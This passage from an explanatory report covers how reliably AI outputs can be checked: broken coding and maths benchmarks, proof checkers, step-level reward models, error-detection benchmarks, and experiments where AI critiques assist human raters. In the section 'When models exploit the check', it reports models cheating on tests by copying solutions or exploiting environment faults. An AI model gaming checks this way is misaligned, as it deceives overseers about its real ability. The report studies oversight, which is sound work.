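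OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and their judgements classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Tasks that the filter didn't flag got no further review, so neither figure includes any faults it missed.

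The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Most of the other broken tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out something the tests required, and a few had descriptions that suggested the wrong behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes those with weak tests, which are easy to pass.

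Models got high scores despite these broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score 72.6%, so the remaining 7.7 points must come from broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most 4.1 of those points. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or faulty descriptions, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original code. The engineers' figures lead to the same conclusion.

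### Wrong reference answers

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed this error.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before publication, but many still had errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed again and estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

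The mathematicians' second reviews seem to have found only about an eighth of the faults that the later audit found. The comparison is rough because Epoch added problems in between and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Still, this peer-review result is much like the *BMJ*'s, and it concerns the reference answers that an automatic check depends on. Epoch doesn't report how many of the faults were wrong answers and how many were errors in the questions.

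*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that correcting the benchmark raised every model's score but left their ranking much the same. We would expect higher scores if the old version had often marked correct answers wrong. The stable ranking suggests that the errors affected all models to a similar degree, so a faulty benchmark can still show which model is better. A training reward, however, has to be correct for each problem, because if the stored answer is wrong, the model loses its reward every time it solves that problem correctly.

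### When models exploit the check

Models sometimes try to pass a test without doing the task, for example by looking for information about the hidden tests or copying a solution they can access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

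Cheating can have a very large effect on a model's measured ability. METR rates models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

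| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, including further benchmark scores from OpenAI, it believed the model wasn't far ahead of its leading rivals, so the highest figure is almost certainly misleading. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

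The lowest figure counts cheating as failure only where METR found it, so any cheating it missed counts as success. An executable verifier usually removes the need for a person to check the output, but when a model tries to cheat, somebody has to read what it did. If nobody does during training, the cheating earns a full reward. Later experiments show what models learn from that.

### What a proof checker certifies

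A proof checker leaves much less room for this than a unit test, because a proof has to establish its conclusion for every case. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Epoch checks the proofs with Comparator, a program from Lean's developers designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Epoch assumes that Lean, like all software, has bugs, but expects them to cause false passes extremely rarely.

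The weak point in proof checking is the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating this into Lean, the statement becomes false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a model could disprove it in one line. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but an automatic score would wrongly count it as a disproof of Fermat's last theorem.

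Epoch took the formal statements for 50 of the 68 Erdős problems from an existing Google project. AI wrote the other 18, which are fairly simple and have passed Epoch's first review. But Epoch says that its staff aren't Lean experts, that these 18 may contain mistakes, and that it is looking for experts to check them.

People can do this kind of checking far more easily than they can check whole proofs, because they have far less to read. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the original could cite. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the derivation. A mathematician has to check only that the theorem statement and the definitions it uses mean what they should, though reviewers can still miss a mistake there.

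But the effort of writing in Lean limits how much a checker can cover. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. A model might find a correct argument and still fail because it can't complete the formal version within the budget.

Unit tests have the same gap between what they specify and what people want. The test that required `get_annotation` and the tests that did not cover imaginary coordinates both described the intended behaviour badly. A formal proof that a program meets its specification would cover the inputs that tests miss, but somebody would still have to write the specification, and most software has no complete one.

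### Outputs that no verifier covers

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and those proofs still need human graders. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test whose organisers paid experts to grade AI proofs and brought them together at Harvard for two days of intensive review. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, as many journals do, and some proofs fell close to that line. The graders therefore had to judge how serious each flaw was, which isn't necessary when checking whether a final answer matches.

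Tests also miss much of what makes code good. METR's maintainers rejected working patches because they were hard to read or didn't follow the project's style. Such faults make the code harder to change later, even if it runs perfectly now, and human reviewers or critique models have to look for them.

For professional work in general, a developer may have no reference answer. OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole, an approach it calls expensive but increasingly necessary. A meeting summary, advice about a difficult colleague, or a plan for an experiment may also lack a reference answer. Programs can check parts of such outputs, such as whether a percentage follows from the counts beside it or whether a cited paper exists. But a person or a model still has to judge, for example, whether a planned clinical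 trial would compare the right groups of patients.

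## Benchmarks of error detection: single steps and whole manuscripts

When no program can check an output, a person or a model has to read it, and the difficulty of finding errors depends heavily on its length. A rater can judge each line of a six-line solution to a school mathematics problem separately, while a reviewer of a manuscript with hundreds of statements has to choose which ones to examine. Researchers have tested error detection in both kinds of text, mostly with AI models as the checkers.

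### Feedback on each step

Process supervision gives feedback on every step of a model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known comparison of the two. It used MATH, a collection of competition problems whose final answers a program can check.

A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The team collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To avoid wasting labels on obvious mistakes, it mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. For each wrong solution, the team trained on the labels only up to the first mistake.

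The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

In the tests, each reward model picked the solution it rated highest from many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model picked a solution with the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On newer exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

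The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They replaced human labellers with their large step-trained model and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Feedback on steps still produced clearly better reward models. But Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two methods gave similar final results on grade-school problems, so the advantage may depend on the difficulty of the material. Lightman and colleagues also tested only how well a reward model chooses between finished solutions, and didn't use it to train the model that wrote them.

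Having people label each step is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The Math-Shepherd method has a model continue from a given step many times, and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This measures whether the step can lead to the right answer, not whether it is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Good step labels still seem to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the reward model with the most step-level training data was the best overall at locating errors, and one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

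### How well models check short solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test of this skill. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to math problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad level. The solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on the source of the problems. A checker has to identify the earliest wrong step or declare the solution correct.

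Half of the solutions in each group had reached the right final answer. Many of those still contained a mistake, and the share rose steeply with difficulty:

| Source of the problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 51.8% |

An answer check would have given full reward to all of these solutions. On the hardest problems, it would have rewarded faulty reasoning about as often as sound reasoning.

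People also struggled to find the wrong step. The labellers had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated so often that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Up to five people labelled each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three labellers agreed. This removed many of the most debatable cases from the benchmark, which probably makes checkers look better than they would in use.

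*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a harder successor to ProcessBench. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof. Experts judged all 1,860 steps and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The specialised reward model with the best ProcessBench score, 78.3 out of 100, scored 37.3 at locating errors on Hard2Verify.

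These scores combine the share of correct solutions that a checker passes with the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the step with the error. Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of these shares, from which we can calculate the shares themselves. The table shows the results when each model judged every step of a solution.

| Checker | Correct solutions passed | Faulty solutions rejected | First wrong step located |
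|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 16% | 4% |

The weaker checkers failed by accepting almost everything. The stronger ones were much better at rejecting a faulty solution than at finding its first error. Similarly, the *BMJ*'s reviewers recommended rejection far more often than the number of errors they found would suggest. All five checkers are 2025 models or older, and newer ones may well do better.

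Reasoning at greater length raised a smaller model's score for judging steps from about 60 to 71. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the same model, gpt-oss-20B, made almost no difference.

Short texts aren't necessarily quick for people to check. The experts spent more than 500 hours on the 200 solutions, including several rounds of review. They spent about two and a half hours per solution, longer than the *BMJ*'s reviewers averaged on a whole paper.

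### Searching whole papers

Tests on full papers use either errors that authors have admitted or errors that researchers have planted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that had led to a published correction or a retraction. SPOT includes only errors that the paper's authors had acknowledged and that a reader could find in the paper itself. The papers average about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) and 18 images.

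OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. These figures mean that it reported about four problems per paper, nearly all of which were not on the list. Most of the other nine models found less than 7% of the errors. Running o3 four times and combining the results raised its detection rate to about 38%.

The 6.1% figure depends on treating the list of known errors as complete. To test that, Son and colleagues asked specialists to read some of the reports that matched no known error. The specialists found only one genuine error among them, a wrong unit. In a mathematics paper withdrawn because of a gap in its central argument, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other was the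 concentration in the final mixture.

The same version of o3 looked much better on a “withdrawn papers” test. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used 245 papers that had been withdrawn from arXiv, a public preprint archive, with an author's comment describing the error. Each model could list up to five problems. o3 listed the stated error for 48% of the papers when it read the PDF and 51% when it read the source file.

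Some of this difference comes from the material. More than half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics, whereas 27 of SPOT's 91 errors were duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On the 48 SPOT errors that didn't require looking at a figure, its detection rate was 35%. SPOT's scoring was also stricter, because the model had to give the error's correct location.

The choice of judge mattered even more. Zhang and Abernethy used two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself, and counted an error as found only if both agreed. o3 would have found 80% of the errors by Gemini's verdicts alone and 50% by its own. In one case, Gemini accepted a complaint about an unnumbered equation on the grounds that it was very probably equation 13, which the author had mentioned. Together, the judges confirmed about 30% of o3's reports as real problems, but no person checked the reports, so the true figure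 is unknown.

The largest of these benchmarks, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), contains 713 altered versions of recent machine-learning papers, each with one planted error. To create the errors, an AI model extracted a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. Five AI models then listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT 5 listed the error for 39.1% of the papers, but ranked it first for only 9.0%. The other four models found between 20% and 35% of the errors.

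People who reviewed a sample of the planted errors judged 93% of them valid. But the errors are deliberately difficult, because Xi and colleagues removed any that the model that wrote them could find when told that a claim had been broken. This step removed 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors written by GPT 5 that had passed the earlier filters. The 39.1% therefore can't be used as an estimate for ordinary errors or compared with the *BMJ*'s 29%.

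Even so, the results for short solutions are much better than those for papers. GPT-5 located the first wrong step in about two thirds of faulty Olympiad solutions, which were hard. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in subject as well as length, but it suggests a tool might detect errors better by treating a paper as a collection of short texts.

### Splitting a paper into segments

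Google built such a tool, which Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. It works in four stages:

1. A model divides the paper into segments by theme, such as a proof or a set of experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages don't have to be adjacent.
2. It gives each segment a light, medium or high computing budget, depending on how dense and complex the segment is.
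3. A separate reviewing process checks each segment. It has the full paper as context but concentrates on its own part.
4. Another model merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check, for example, that a theorem mentioned in a report exists.

The design responds to the weaknesses of two simpler methods. A single model call may run out of room for reasoning before it has checked every proof. Repeating the call ten times finds more errors, but the calls may all concentrate on the same sections, and someone has to read ten lists of complaints. If each list has ten items and each call has a 10% chance of including the critical error, a reader would go through about 100 items to find it once.

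Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. It found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while one ordinary call to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). That is a large gain, but with so few errors the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 74% to 96% for the tool and 38% to 72% for the single call.

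The developers also did their own grading. An AI grader decided whether each report contained the known error, and one of the paper's authors checked every decision. They compared the results with SPOT's 21.1%, but that figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, under stricter scoring. In 2025, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in at least one of four attempts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the paper, because the tool also used far more computation than a single call.

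Web search is another possible problem, because the authors' comments about the errors are online. Zhang and Abernethy switched it off in their tests for this reason. The Paper Assistant Tool searches the web when it merges its reports, and Jayaram and colleagues don't mention blocking those comments. The search comes after the detailed checking, so it may have had no effect. Memory of the retractions probably didn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), three open models without web access recognised only 12% to 18% of 161 widely publicised retracted articles as retracted.

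The most important missing figure is the number of false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that the tool sometimes flags a valid argument as wrong, but they don't give its precision on the 26 papers or test it on papers without known errors. With a detection rate of 89.7%, the tool would be much more useful if it raised two false alarms per paper than if it raised thirty.

### How false alarms add up

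A checker that examines a text step by step can raise a false alarm at every step. If it wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, independently each time, a correct ten-step solution passes with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. A correct 300-step text passes with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%.

The last column of the table assumes that one step in the text is wrong and that the checker has an 80% chance of catching it.

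| Steps in the text | Correct text passes | False alarms in a correct text, on average | Precision if one step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.6 | 58% |
| 100 | 13% | 2 | 29% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 6 | 12% |

The checker is equally good in every row. To pass 82% of correct 300-step texts, it could flag only about one correct step in 1,500.

This affects training as well as publishing. If a developer withholds the reward whenever the checker raises an alarm, nearly every long output fails, whether or not it is sound, so the feedback carries almost no information. Comparing two outputs by their number of alarms doesn't help much. If one output has a single wrong step and the other has none, and ties are split evenly, the comparison ranks the flawed one lower about 83% of the time when each output has ten steps, but only about 59% of the time when each has 300.

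False alarms are not independent in practice, so the calculation is too pessimistic for some texts. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to about 12% of correct steps overall, and to between 7% and 15% depending on which model had written them. If its false alarms were independent, it would pass a correct nine-step solution only 32% of the time, but it passed 81% of correct solutions. The false alarms must have clustered, either in a few correct solutions or in solutions that also contained a real mistake, where a false alarm still leads to the right verdict.

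For full papers, however, some models come close to the bottom row of the table. Thelwall gave three open models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained clear errors in its research methods, telling the models not to mention errors they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. Depending on the journal, GPT-OSS 120B reported them in 58% to 95% of articles, and DeepSeek R1 70B in 58% to 86% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer.

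Some of these reports may be correct, since published articles do contain errors. But the models disagreed widely about the same journals. For *Humanities*, Gemma reported clear errors in 97% of articles and GPT-OSS in 58%. Thelwall also checked some of the claims in 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and others concerned slips such as a missing decimal point. He found two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure about. The models were fairly small and the prompt was simple, and a stronger system might be more selective.

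A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If a separate process re-examines each alarm and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 20, the expected number in a 300-step text falls from six to 0.3, and a correct text passes about 74% of the time. The merging stage of Google's tool has a similar purpose. The second check will also dismiss some real errors, and it may repeat the first checker's misreadings if the two are similar, so a developer would have to measure both effects.

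### What checking in pieces misses

Some faults, such as omissions, are not confined to a single step. In one Hard2Verify proof, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but covered only one. An AI checker accepted the step, while the human experts noticed the missing case. The experts could check for this because an argument by cases must cover every case. A clinical report that never mentions the patients who dropped out may contain no sentence that a step-by-step checker could mark as wrong.

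Contradictions between distant sections are also hard to detect. A methods section may describe 120 participants and a table 30 pages later only 112, and each number looks plausible on its own. SPOT includes 18 errors in which values in the text, tables or figures did not match. Giving every reviewing process the full paper should help, as should segments that combine distant pages, but the published test of Google's tool covered only equations and proofs. Access to the full text also doesn't ensure that a model relates its parts correctly, since o3 had the full chemistry paper when it mistook two different concentrations for a contradiction.

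A study can also carry out a bad design without a single mistake. Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to patients who arrive on weekdays and the old drug to those who arrive at weekends. The report may describe this accurately, with correct averages and a conclusion that seems to follow. The comparison is still unfair, because weekend patients may be more seriously ill. To find this flaw, a checker has to ask whether the method can answer the question, because checking individual lines won't reveal it.

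The benchmarks provide little evidence of how well models detect errors in experimental setup in full papers. Only two of SPOT's 91 errors are of this kind. The Tampered ML benchmark tests the skill more directly, but its proposals are only about 1,000 words long.

### Which AI outputs resemble manuscripts

Many outputs that developers collect feedback on are still short. A factual answer, a single function or a solution to a textbook problem has few enough steps that a rater can check them all and false alarms stay manageable. Contest proofs of about nine steps are also short enough, although the Hard2Verify experts needed hours to check each one.

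Other outputs now have the length and structure of a paper. Earlier sections described AI-written literature reviews, an 18-page proof of an Erdős problem, and software tasks that would take a person many hours. Models also draft research manuscripts. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 17.5% of computer-science abstracts posted on arXiv in 2024 showed signs of AI writing. Detection rates for manuscripts are more relevant to work of this kind.

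An executable verifier can check a long program or formal proof, so length alone doesn't make an output hard to check. A report on an experiment that an AI agent designed, ran and interpreted is closer to what the *BMJ*'s reviewers received. A developer can split such a report into segments, but somebody still has to read all of it to judge whether the experiment was worth running as designed.

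## Controlled experiments in which AI critiques assist human raters

A critique model can do some of this reading, so that a rater judges a few suspected errors instead of searching for them. Testing whether this improves feedback requires comparing the assisted rater with both the rater alone and the AI alone. Suppose a rater judges 70% of answers correctly, the AI 90%, and the rater with the AI's help 85%. The help raises the rater's accuracy by 15 points, but the developer would get better feedback from the AI alone.

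AI-assisted raters usually find it harder to outperform the AI alone than to outperform unaided raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people have more trouble adding anything useful when the AI is the better judge.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

*Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022) reports an early test of AI critiques by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a text, then asked paid labellers to look for flaws with or without the critiques. Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques helped with ordinary mistakes and with summaries that people had written to mislead.

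OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a request and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. Most of its training data came from contractors who also rated answers for ChatGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
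2. The contractor ran an existing critique model on the altered code three times, to check that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.

The researchers then used these rankings to train CriticGPT by ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers.

The planted bug gives contractors a known error to look for in each critique. Without one, they may not notice that a critique has missed a serious problem, and they agreed less often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

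In one example, a user asked for a Python function that would open only files inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in "/safedir_old". CriticGPT pointed out this security hole, as well as a much smaller issue, that the function opened files only for reading.

### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

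For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors then rated the human and AI critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On code with planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. The test favoured CriticGPT because it had trained on similar bugs, but an ordinary version of ChatGPT without that training also caught many more than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote short reviews. They also mention that the contractors didn't know some code libraries well and that some bugs were difficult.

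The raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. These errors came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. The test therefore leaves out any natural errors that people overlook, where a critic could help most.

CriticGPT also raised more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. The researchers could adjust this by generating many critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones. The researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

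### What people added to the critic's work

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but added new ones less often. McAleese and colleagues call a critique comprehensive if it leaves out no clear and serious problem. On ChatGPT's own errors, the edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the critiques contractors wrote alone.

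The contractors therefore improved precision without raising the detection rate. CriticGPT could also avoid false alarms by writing less, but it then left out more real problems. At the same rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints, the edited critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Raters' overall preferences did not show this advantage. They chose the edited critiques over those of unaided humans 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT's own.

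### Answers that a first rater called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

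The difference between 24% and 6% could come entirely from the choice of which answers to recheck, so it doesn't measure how much a critique helps a reviewer. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, and an unaided second rater would mark down 60 of them, or 6%. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers and these include all 60, an unaided rater who saw only the flagged answers would mark down 24% of them. Choosing answers this way would still be useful to a developer who can't afford to have every answer rated twice.

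The reviewers might also have accepted some false criticisms. The experiment had no independent record of which answers were flawed, so we can't tell how many of the newly found problems were real.

In a test with known answers, however, critiques did not significantly improve contractors' choices. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code.

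The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for these solutions. They had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to get correct ones for such hard problems, but generated only one critique per solution, using an early critic. The result matters because RLHF normally relies on raters choosing between outputs, and a critic that finds more bugs in typical code won't necessarily help them choose between two solutions to a hard problem.

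### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of comparison on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. The 475 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research studies. They could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking.

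The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the team had trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Since the checker and the model it checked were both versions of Gemini, they may have made some of the same mistakes. Other studies have measured this problem directly.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times. A program discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict among these became the AI's answer, and the share of results with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 results, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

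The researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of the human raters when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the switch brought a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
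| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence judging the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

An appendix gives a higher figure of 84.7% for the human majority vote, but this is still below the AI's score. People can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are if they replace its judgments only where it is weak. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which it was here but may not be for other tasks. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. But a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain didn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

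When people judged all the sentences themselves, even with the AI's help, they were no more accurate than the AI alone. They lost too much accuracy on the many sentences where the AI was confident and nearly always right.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

The next experiment tested what raters should see when they judge the uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. Raters were most accurate when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict removed most of the gain.

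| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

We calculated the 45% from the other figures in its row. It is an example of over-reliance, or accepting an assistant's incorrect judgement. Unaided raters judged 61.5% of these sentences correctly, so the AI's explanation must have led some raters away from a correct answer. Every rater had read warnings that the AI could be mistaken.

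A verdict alone caused a smaller drop, which wasn't statistically significant. The drop was significant when the verdict came with either a confidence score or the reasoning and evidence behind it. Raters seem to have been more willing to follow a verdict that came with some apparent justification.

Quotations, by contrast, leave the rater to draw the conclusion. The program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI couldn't invent one. The AI may still find a good source but misread it. If it quotes a page saying that a bridge opened in 1932 but accepts a claim that the bridge opened in 1923, a rater who sees only the quotation can still get the right answer. A rater who also sees the AI's verdict may not read the quotation closely.

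Selecting the quotations also mattered. Raters who saw the search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, about as often as raters with no help. They spent the longest on each sentence, probably because they had so much to read.

Compared with showing evidence alone, showing everything raises raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 19 when the AI is wrong. If the accuracy rates in the table also hold for other sentences, showing everything helps only where the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI is more accurate than either group of raters. If a developer can use the AI's own verdict in those cases, there is almost no reason to show it to a rater.

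In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Even with this incentive, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided participants on sentences where the AI was wrong.

### How practice removed the benefit

Comparing the 91.3% for evidence-assisted raters with the 89.3% for unaided ones exaggerates the value of the evidence. The unaided raters came from the first round of the study, while the evidence-assisted raters came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part. Many of the evidence-assisted raters had therefore practised the task.

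Jain and colleagues then ran another round with the same pool of raters, testing assisted and unaided people at the same time. A single unaided person was right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the previous experiment to 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% people had achieved there with evidence. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

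The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and the majority vote of these practised raters decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when the raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Splitting the work this way still beat the AI alone, but the evidence raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

This is probably because the AI had been doing work that raters were learning to do themselves. A beginner may not know what to search for or which source to trust, and a few good quotations solve both problems. An experienced rater can find similar quotations without help, but a wrong verdict from the AI can still mislead them. Professional raters with months of experience may therefore gain less than the first evidence experiment suggests, unless the AI can find things they can't.

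### Two AI advisers on opposite sides

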